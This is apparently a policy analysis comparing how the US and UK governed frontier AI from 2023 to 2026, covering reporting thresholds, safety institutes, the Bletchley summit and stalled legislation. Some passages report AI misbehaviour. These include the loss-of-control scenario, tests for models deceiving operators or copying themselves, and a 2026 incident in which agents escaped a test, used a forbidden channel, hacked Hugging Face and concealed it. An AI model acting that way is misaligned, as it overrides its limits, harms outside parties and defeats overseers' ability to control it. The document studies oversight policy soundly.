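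If the developer of the chatbot that can help someone start an epidemic had trained it with as much compute as Llama 3, the interim rules would have required no report on it, whatever it could do. The reporting requirement depended only on compute, even though the definition of a dual-use model was based on dangerous abilities. Raimondo could have closed this gap by changing the technical conditions, but officials would first have needed some way to learn of dangerous models below the compute threshold.

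The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a model that specialises in DNA or proteins could be dangerous with much less training. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens of DNA data needs 1.2 × 10²³ operations. That is over the biological threshold, but the model has fewer than the "tens of billions of parameters" that a dual-use foundation model must have. The interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold, so the developer should probably have reported it, but a lawyer could have argued otherwise.

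The cluster threshold, by contrast, applied to hardware, regardless of who owned it or what they were training. A cluster at the threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training is slower, and at 40% of that speed the same number of operations would take about a month.

Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Meta used 16,384 to train Llama 3. A cluster of that size, again running at 40% of its maximum, could still pass 10²⁶ operations in about six months, and its owner would then have to report the model but not the cluster.

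### Biology, foreign customers and open models

Other parts of the order dealt with biological weapons more directly. Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction and to recommend ways to regulate the models involved. The Department of Energy was to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Defense Department was to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

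The most practical of these measures concerned companies that make DNA to order. Even with excellent instructions from a chatbot, someone who wants to build a pathogen may need to buy genetic material. The president's science office, which had written the Blueprint, had 180 days to produce a framework that would encourage these companies to screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund biological research would then require researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The requirement would not have bound the DNA companies, but it would have given them a good commercial reason to comply. It would also have offered some protection against models that no threshold covered.

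Biden also told Raimondo to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The interim test for such models combined the general threshold and the cluster threshold. Biden relied on a different statute for the reporting requirement, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the duties could begin only after the department had issued the regulations.

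Biden's order did not restrict the publication of model weights. It acknowledged that releasing weights could benefit innovation but also let people remove a model's safeguards, and it gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back. A company planning to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to report on it like any other developer, but could then have published them.

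### A safety institute at NIST

The order does not mention a safety institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023), while Raimondo and Harris were in Britain for Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit. The department placed the institute inside NIST, which was already responsible for much of the order's technical work.

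Its main task was to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The Blueprint had created no such body. The new body would develop testing standards, provide places for researchers to study new risks, and work with its British counterpart.

In February 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped write the order, as the institute's first director. Elham Tabassi, who had led development of NIST's risk framework, became chief technology officer. Kelly described the order's tasks for NIST as the first priority in the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

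Congress provided $10 million to set up the institute in its 2024 fiscal year budget, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. Britain had announced far more, £100 million, for its own taskforce. The institute also had no power of its own to demand access to a model. In terms of institutions, the United States had moved beyond the Blueprint after 393 days, but with a small body that depended on companies' cooperation and on whatever the Commerce Department could learn through the order.

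### Civil rights provisions in the same order

The new measures did not replace the Blueprint's agenda. In the order, Biden cited the Blueprint as one of the steps his administration would build on, and he devoted a section to equity and civil rights.

Much of it continued work that agencies had started or promised in 2022. At the Blueprint's launch, the White House had promised guidance on tenant screening. Biden gave the housing department 180 days to add to that guidance, including by explaining how the use of eviction and criminal records can lead to discrimination. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring.

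Other provisions turned the Blueprint's general principles into instructions for particular programmes. The health department had to publish a plan for the use of automated systems in public benefits. The plan was to promote notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to human reviewers, which closely match the Blueprint's principles on notice and human alternatives. The department also had to set up a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI, such as those the sepsis system in the Blueprint's example might have produced.

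In his executive order, Biden asked the attorney general for a report on AI in criminal justice, covering sentencing, parole, police surveillance and predictive policing. For the time being, the order left police most of the freedom they had under the Blueprint's disclaimer, but the report was to recommend safeguards and limits on use.

The order's strongest link to the Blueprint was in the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Biden told the budget office to require minimum practices "derived from" the Blueprint, such as public consultation and human review of adverse decisions. The Blueprint's defenders had also looked to independent regulators for enforcement, but Biden could only encourage these agencies to act, as he did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on bias in lending and the Federal Trade Commission on protecting competition among AI companies.

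## How quickly did the United Kingdom move beyond the white paper?

Rishi Sunak discussed "existential threats" with the heads of three AI companies 56 days after the white paper came out. After 162 days, the government had a team whose stated job was to evaluate risks from frontier models, and after 218 days it made that team permanent as the AI Safety Institute. During this time, ministers imposed no duties on developers and kept the white paper's framework.

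| Date in 2023 | Step | Days after the white paper | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce | 26 | 145 |
| 24 May | Sunak meets three chief executives | 56 | 175 |
| 7 June | Announcement of a global summit on AI safety | 70 | 189 |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes the Taskforce's chair | 81 | 200 |
| 7 September | New name, Frontier AI Taskforce | 162 | 281 |
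| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute | 211 | 330 |
| 1 November | Summit opens at Bletchley Park | 217 | 336 |
| 2 November | Founding paper of the Institute | 218 | 337 |

Counting from the July 2022 policy paper instead would add 254 days to every figure in the third column.

### A body to build British AI

The Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, an industrial project that the government announced in March 2023 in a review of foreign and defence policy published shortly before the white paper. The white paper describes the Taskforce in one sentence, as a way to "build UK capability" and harness the benefits of foundation models. The paragraph around that sentence contains nothing about risk.

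On 24 April, Sunak and Michelle Donelan gave the Taskforce £100 million. Under the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and the first pilots in public services were due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capability, roughly meaning that Britain could build and run such models without depending on foreign companies. They modelled the Taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and its chair would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

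The Taskforce would work on safe and reliable models, mostly so that businesses and the public would trust them enough to use them. Donelan went a little further and called safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop". But the announcement contains nothing about weapons or loss of control, and "safe" seems to have meant something like good enough for a hospital or a school.

The government committed the money 26 days after the white paper was published, but for a purpose the paper had already included, so that is a poor date to mark the start of frontier safety policy.

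### Three chief executives in Downing Street

A better candidate is 24 May, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan as technology secretary, joined them. In a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", voluntary safety measures that the companies were considering, and ways for countries to work together.

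The White House had held a similar meeting twenty days earlier, and its published account does not describe any catastrophe. The British statement was blunter, and it left out the white paper's qualification that existential risk was improbable.

Those two words are limited evidence of a change, however, because the British government had already written about such risks in its 2021 strategy and in the white paper. The change in May was that a prime minister raised the risks with the companies whose models might pose them, and the companies put their names to the resulting statement. The statement does not explain what the threats were or what anyone would do about them.

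The rest of the statement was closer to the policy set out in March. Sunak cited the white paper as proof that Britain had an "agile" response to AI. The chief executives promised to work with the Taskforce, mainly on using AI to improve public services, although the government added that the Taskforce would also advance approaches to safety.

### Reports that the white paper was out of date

Three days later, Churchill (2023) reported in the *Daily Mail* article *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* that Sunak believed the white paper was "already out of date" and was planning a rapid overhaul of the rules. Churchill gave no quotation or source for this belief. Downing Street said only that Sunak and Google's Sundar Pichai had discussed safe and responsible AI at a meeting and would stay in touch.

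In the *New Statesman* article *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, Hayward (2023) recalled that the government had started telling journalists it would take a harder line after scientists issued "apocalyptic warnings" and people panicked about ChatGPT. But as of 13 June, he could find no new regulation to match. He wrote that Sunak had become more careful to acknowledge AI's dangers, while policy remained light-touch.

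Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023) records that on 14 June Labour's Lucy Powell asked Smith whether she agreed with the prime minister that her white paper was "now defunct". Smith replied that Sunak had set out the right approach that week and that it was "pro-innovation", but she did not deny that he thought the white paper was defunct.

Smith had defended the framework more directly earlier in the same session. Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative, urged her to regulate swiftly, arguing that the long struggle over the Online Safety Bill had shown how hard it was to fit rules to a technology afterwards. Smith distinguished regulation from legislation, saying that existing regulators could act flexibly and the government therefore did not need a new law to regulate AI.

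Two weeks later her junior minister, Paul Scully, told the Commons that the white paper "remains very much in date because of its flexibility", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He said ministers had designed it to deal with unforeseen risks as well as known ones. He also said industry supported it, citing the 2022 consultation, which had closed before ChatGPT came out.

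Scully had a point about flexibility, since principles as general as "safety, security and robustness" can cover almost any new danger, but they do not give a regulator powers it lacks. The reports about Sunak's private view may well have been accurate, and if so, he acted on it through a summit and a research team. The overhaul of the rules that the *Daily Mail* had predicted did not follow that year.

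### How the Taskforce turned to safety

The Taskforce changed purpose between 24 May and 12 June. In the first week of that period, ministers still presented it mainly as a way to build British capability. In a speech at London Tech Week on 12 June, seven weeks after ministers announced the £100 million, Sunak said the money would pay for "cutting-edge safety research". Hayward noticed the difference and quoted the April press release's references to sovereign capability against him.

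In between, dozens of experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do, and Sunak had announced the summit. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 7 June, cited the experts' warning and said that countries, companies and researchers would agree on measures to evaluate and monitor "the most significant risks from AI", including those from frontier systems. The government would need something to show at the summit, which probably helped to settle what the Taskforce should do first.

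The government continued to seek investment at the same time. The same press release announced that Palantir, an American software company, would put its European headquarters for AI in Britain. Dods Political Intelligence's *Unlocking innovation* (2024) records that Sunak expressed a similar ambition in the London speech, saying Britain should be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Safety had become a field in which Britain could lead, so it fitted the government's economic ambitions better than one might expect. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), nevertheless read the speech as a further step away from an "innovation-first approach".

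On 18 June the government made the new emphasis official by appointing Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, to lead its Foundation Model Taskforce. The government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research "a key focus" in the months before the summit. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. AI companies had also promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety work. Like the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained a month later, this promise had no legal backing.

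Hogarth published his first progress report on 7 September and announced the taskforce's new name with it. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". As examples, Hogarth said that a system approaching human skill at writing software could worsen cyberattacks, and that one getting better at modelling biology could worsen biological threats. He wanted a neutral third party to test for both risks, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework".

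Much of the report is about hiring. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had just published a policy on foundation models, but when Hogarth arrived in June it had about 1,500 civil servants and only one researcher in frontier AI. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had interrupted his doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks later the team had more than fifty years of experience between them. Hogarth proposed this total as a measure of the state's capacity, though it is slightly flattering because adding up years of experience makes a small team sound large.

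The advisory board's membership reflected the change in purpose. Three of its seven members came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Two were AI researchers with a strong interest in extreme risks: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Only one, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, joined to represent the everyday uses that had been the aim in April.

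The first partners included the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems could copy themselves and adapt. The Collective Intelligence Project would help test for social effects. Hogarth did not report on the pilots in public services, although the first was due seven weeks later.

In a statement of 19 September, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers still expected the Taskforce to strengthen British AI and find uses for frontier models in the public sector. They said its new name recognised its role in evaluating systems that "could pose significant risks to public safety and global security". By 30 October, when Hogarth (2023) published a second report, the research team had tripled its capacity and had eleven partner organisations, including some working on biosecurity and on deceptive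 behaviour by AI systems.

### What the autumn papers added

A week before the summit, the government published a set of papers on frontier AI. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, and a report on generative AI that drew partly on intelligence assessments. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, contributed a study of future risks.

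The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* is largely about the dangers of the most capable models. It groups these dangers into misuse, harms to society and loss of control. The white paper had barely touched on loss of control.

*Frontier AI*, excerpted in the forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, describes how losing control of AI could lead to catastrophe. AI agents might exceed human experts at things like political strategy, weapons design or improving themselves. They would also need some control over something important, such as military or financial systems, which people might give them or they might gain themselves. Many experts considered this a real possibility and thought the loss of control might be permanent. Others doubted that anyone would ever build such agents. The paper called the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

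That is more useful than the white paper's "high impact but low probability" because it explains which steps would have to happen and where the experts disagree, without implying that anyone knows the odds.

Part of the government had begun to study frontier AI within about a month of the white paper. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) consulted more than fifty experts between April and September 2023. It gave the government's definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and noted that these systems "can exhibit dangerous capabilities". The definition changes as the technology advances and contains no figure for training compute, which suits a research team but would make it awkward as a legal threshold.

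The UK government stated that the discussion paper "does not represent government policy", much as the White House science office had said of the Blueprint. The paper, published in October, discussed existential risk far more fully than the one sentence ministers had adopted as policy in March.

### The summit and its declaration

Two weeks before the meeting, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to say that AI could cause "catastrophic harm".

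The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November said there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. It expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. According to the AI Safety Institute, 28 countries backed the Declaration, including the United States and China, as did the European Union.

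The Declaration is not binding, and it does not go as far as Sunak's joint statement of May, which referred to "existential threats". It mattered because China and the United States had agreed to the same description of the problem, and because a British government could no longer easily treat that problem as a fringe concern.

The discussions went into more detail than the Declaration. One roundtable dealt with loss of control. In another, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), participants agreed that potential benefits did not justify skipping or rushing safety testing. They also observed that nobody can withdraw an openly published model once it turns out to be dangerous. Critics complained that the agenda neglected harms people were already suffering, though the Taskforce's partners and the discussion paper covered some of those.

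The summit also led to a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it, with an advisory panel drawn from the countries that had attended. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak had announced the Institute on 26 October, and Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee on 2 November that its founding paper would appear that day. Accounts of the Institute's age differ by a week because of these two dates. The Institute was mainly a new status for the existing Taskforce. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as the Taskforce on "a permanent footing". Hogarth stayed on as chair, and his researchers became the Institute's first staff.

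The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is a command paper, so it has the same standing as the white paper. Donelan wrote both forewords. In March she had reassured readers by comparing AI to satnavs and film recommendation software. In November she called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. The government also repeated, this time in a policy paper, that some experts feared losing control of advanced systems, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences".

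The Institute would test advanced models, do its own research on safety and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its first tests would cover four subjects:

- whether a model helps people to do harm, for example through cybercrime or biological and chemical science
- its effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- how well its safeguards hold up, and how secure it is
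- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The second item covered some of the white paper's concerns. The others are close to what American companies had promised in July to test for, but a government would run these tests. The scope also included narrow systems with a high potential for harm, so a program that only designs proteins could qualify.

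The founding paper divided the Taskforce's two purposes between the Institute, which took the safety research, and the department, which kept the work on public services and British capability. Ministers had originally announced the £100 million for the department's share of the work, but they now counted it as spending on AI safety and said it was more than any other country was spending. By late November the original purpose had become much less urgent. In the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said the government would have to wait for evidence on whether Britain needed a language model of its own.

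Camrose put the Institute's budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total, provided it could show that it was still worth the money. It would also have priority on the public computing facilities that the white paper had presented as a way to build British AI. About a year after Hogarth had found only one technical researcher in place, the Institute had more than thirty and had begun to test models before their release (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

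### An addition to the white paper

At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Camrose to admit that the government had shifted its emphasis "very much to safety first" since the white paper. "I do acknowledge that", he replied. He conceded that the white paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but said its substance had not.

He was right that the substance of the framework survived. In November it still relied on the five principles and existing regulators, without new law. The UK government wrote in the Institute's founding paper that the Institute was "not a regulator" and that its work would complement the white paper's approach. Ministers had expected a first version of the framework's central functions to take at least a year, but by 19 September, day 174, they had told UK Parliament that the central risk function existed.

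The Institute nevertheless took over the most serious part of that unit's work, on existential and biological risks. Camrose told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that the unit focused on "today's technology" and on helping regulators, while the Institute would study the frontier. One of his officials added that the unit still considered every kind of AI risk, including frontier risks. She did not know the unit's budget, whereas the Institute's was public and large. This contrast suggests that ministers now cared most about frontier risks.

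The Institute also broke with the principle of regulating "the use – not the technology". Its researchers would examine what a model could do before anyone had built a product on it. The white paper had included only one similar idea, a tentative proposal that developers might report large models. Ministers now accepted that the government must examine the models themselves, but still held that it was too early to regulate them.

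In March 2023 no British official had the job of finding out whether a chatbot could help someone start an epidemic. By the end of the year the Institute did, and biology was among the first subjects on its list. But its researchers could test an unreleased model only if the company gave them access. Companies had promised access to the Taskforce, and ministers had said no more than that they would "seek" to extend those promises to the Institute. The founding paper also ruled out certifying any system as safe or unsafe to release and taking responsibility for the decision, both of which a regulator might do. If a test went badly, the Institute could warn the company and tell ministers, who had no new power to stop the release either.

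The British government added a capable body to examine AI models but otherwise left the white paper's framework alone. It set up institutions quickly and was well ahead of Washington in funding, but by the end of 2023 it had made no progress on rules for developers. Donelan's department had promised to respond to the white paper's consultation that year, after the summit, but did not publish its response until February 2024.

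## Did either government place binding duties on frontier developers?

From 28 January 2024, the United States required companies that were training or planning very large AI models to report on them to the Commerce Department. This duty ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order behind it, and his administration has since relied on voluntary promises. Britain had placed no such duty on developers by early December 2026, although its government first made a case for one in February 2024.

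| Instrument | Who is bound | To do what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty, January 2024 to January 2025 | Developers of very large models, owners of very large clusters | Report on training, security and test results | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| US Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Federal agencies | Review and undo work under the old order | None |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody outside government | Nothing | None |
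| US order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Federal agencies | Challenge state laws | None for developers; states may lose some federal money |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nobody; companies made promises | Set up safety teams, hire outside auditors | None |
| UK consultation response, February 2024 | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026, AI safety powers | Nobody until ministers make regulations | For ministers to decide | For ministers to decide |
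| Proposed clause in the UK cyber bill, October 2026 | Essential services and perhaps their AI suppliers | Mostly for later regulations | Sanctions |

### How far the American reporting duty got

The reporting duty took effect on time. On 29 January 2024, a day after the deadline in Biden's order, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful systems to report, especially on their safety tests.

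Under that Act, wilfully ignoring such a demand is a crime, with a maximum fine of $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but the threat of prison is more serious because it applies to individuals.

The Act also lets the government keep the answers confidential, and outsiders cannot tell how many companies reported or whether officials learned anything alarming. The reports probably covered few, if any, finished models, since Epoch AI found none above the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations until February 2025. They would mostly have described planned or ongoing training and the clusters companies were building.

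In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reporting routine. Each quarter, a company would have to tell the bureau if it had trained a model above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests. The bureau had not finalized the regulation when Biden left office four months later, so the duty still rested on his executive order.

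The next administration would normally have needed longer to remove a final regulation, but the fate of another late Biden rule suggests that finalising this one might not have helped much. In January 2025 the bureau issued export controls on the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries, and a deliberate breach of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

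### Revocation and what replaced it

Developers had reason to expect that the reporting duty would be short-lived. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its election platform to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, ending the reporting duty after 358 days. His repeal order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in total.

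Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. The order placed duties only on the government. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under the old order, suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim, and write an action plan within 180 days.

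The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. Many of its more than 90 recommendations are about building data centres, exporting American technology and removing regulations. But the plan also says that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including through cyberattacks and biological weapons, dangers that Biden had tried to monitor. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, evaluate frontier models for these risks together with the developers. It also proposes, much as Biden had, that federally funded researchers be required to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

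In its wording, then, US policy had not returned to the Blueprint, which contains nothing on either danger. The United States had also kept a testing body, but it had lost the legal power to demand information, and the Center could examine an unreleased model only if the developer agreed.

In December 2025 Trump signed another executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. California and New York had both passed laws that require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation in California. The order could not repeal these laws, so whether these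 duties survived depended on the courts and Congress. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws.

The next federal step on frontier safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was again voluntary. Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only machines far beyond human ability. An executive order issued the same day told agencies to adopt the term but did not change the legal definition of AI.

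Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls were not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors would start work before the standards were settled.

The accord goes further in one respect than the commitments that Biden obtained in July 2023. Those commitments let each company report on its own tests, whereas under the accord an auditor could find that a company had not done what it promised. How much this adds depends on whether the auditor can publish that finding and who chooses the auditor. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, are not among the six. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that misleads customers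 about its own practices, but it can't use that power to make a company hire an auditor or delay a model.

### Britain's case for duties in February 2024

In its response to the white paper consultation, the UK government kept the white paper's framework, under which existing regulators would apply five principles to the uses of AI, and added voluntary measures for developers. It called this combination "right today". But it devoted a long section to the companies that build "highly capable general-purpose AI", which it defined in much the same way as frontier AI.

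Ministers had already accepted in the white paper that a flaw in one general-purpose model can cause harm throughout the economy, and that no regulator's remit fits such a model. Starting from these facts, they now added that developers of these models "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities". In March 2023 they had called specific rules premature and warned that placing too much responsibility on developers would hamper innovation.

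By February 2024 the UK government thought that placing too little responsibility on developers could also discourage firms from adopting AI. It gave the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a tool for shortlisting job applicants. A British company built the tool on a foreign company's foundation model, which was trained on biased employment data. If a rejected applicant complains of discrimination, the law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it had no part in building the model. Other firms might then decide that buying AI is too risky. Some respondents to the 2022 consultation had made a similar argument.

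The UK government proposed to limit any new duties to the few companies whose models crossed "dynamic thresholds", which would combine training compute with tests of the model's capabilities in dangerous areas. This improves on the interim rules in Biden's order, under which a developer did not have to report a dangerous model if it had used too little compute. But a model has to be tested before anyone knows it has crossed a capability threshold, so the scheme would need either a general right of access or developers who tested honestly.

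The possible duties included disclosing information about training data, managing risks, setting up suitable corporate governance and acting against misuse or unfair bias. Ministers proposed no penalties and did not say which regulator would enforce the duties. They also left open whether a government should ever be able to pause a system's development.

More specifically, ministers would legislate only if existing measures were inadequate and they had found a targeted remedy. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and find existing legal powers insufficient. Finally, they would need confidence that the new duties would reduce risk significantly "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

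Some of these conditions are easy to meet. If one important developer broke its promises, that would arguably be enough to show that voluntary measures were failing. The last condition is much harder to meet, because a government can seldom be confident about the effects of a new kind of law before anyone has tried it. A minister who wanted to postpone legislation could cite that condition almost indefinitely.

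Ministers admitted that voluntary measures had weaknesses. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and their commercial interests might not match the public good. If many more firms learned to build such systems, it would become harder to manage them through voluntary measures. The government still intended to "take our time to get this right".

### The bill that never came

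The Conservatives lost the July 2024 election before they had legislated. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It repeated the idea later that month in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, but the speech included no AI bill.

Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he wanted to turn the companies' voluntary agreements into law and give the AI Safety Institute more independence. The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation* (2025) reports that Labour first considered a short bill on large language models that would have required companies to hand over their models to the Institute for testing. Kyle then decided to wait for a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed the safety rules by at least a year.

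The narrow bill would have required a few developers to do one thing that most of them had already promised to do. Copyright was far more divisive, setting musicians, publishers and film-makers against AI companies, so combining the two subjects in one bill made the safety provisions depend on settling a dispute that had little to do with them. The larger bill did not appear either, and the promise was still unfulfilled when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026.

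*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, confirms that the government had introduced no law on the subject by October 2026. It notes a partial exception in section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated material. Ministers had not used the power when the briefing was written. Using it would be quicker than passing a new Act, but illegal images are a very different problem from biological weapons, and a court might strike down a regulation that strayed too far from the power's purpose.

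### Escaped agents and the measures of October 2026

In July 2026 several AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test. They communicated through a message board they were not supposed to use, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Rough adds that they took steps to hide what they had done. This was a small and recoverable case of loss of control, which the government's discussion paper of October 2023 had called hypothetical.

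Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". Ministers had set themselves similar questions in February 2024 as conditions for legislating.

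*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan argued at the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

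The lawyers Breese consulted were not persuaded. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating English law. Owners can sue a developer that trains on their copyrighted work without a licence, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime, and training is lawful if the developer owns or licenses the material. Another limit appeared in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, where the picture agency dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

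Copyright law therefore places a binding duty on some developers, enforced through damages, but it works poorly as a safety rule. A company could train a dangerous model in London if it had paid for all its data, or train it in Texas without paying for any and sell access to British customers.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government could not rely solely on companies to assess their own models. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, now had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own software, after pilots in 18 departments had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses. Officials would also plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious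 harm, and study ways to verify companies' claims about their systems.

None of this placed a binding duty on developers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan telling the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The Blueprint had made almost the same request four years earlier, and neither request had legal force.

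In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but stressed that laws achieve little without expert institutions. He recalled that laws to protect children in mills did little good until 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors.

The comparison is a good one, but it also counts against his policy. The Institute has far more staff than the inspectors of 1833 but lacks their legal right to enter a factory and question the people in it without negotiating with the owner. Narayan disclosed in his written statement that the government had spent the previous weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release.

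### The clause in the cyber bill

The most concrete legal proposal concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. Narayan wrote on 12 October that the government was considering how the bill could address cyberattacks by AI and loss of control. He mentioned reporting near misses, which are incidents that could have caused harm but didn't.

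Ministers tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry.

In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly. She argues that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused. On this reading, the clause would be the first British law to put safety duties on frontier developers. The bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 allowed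 fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for serious breaches of the security rules.

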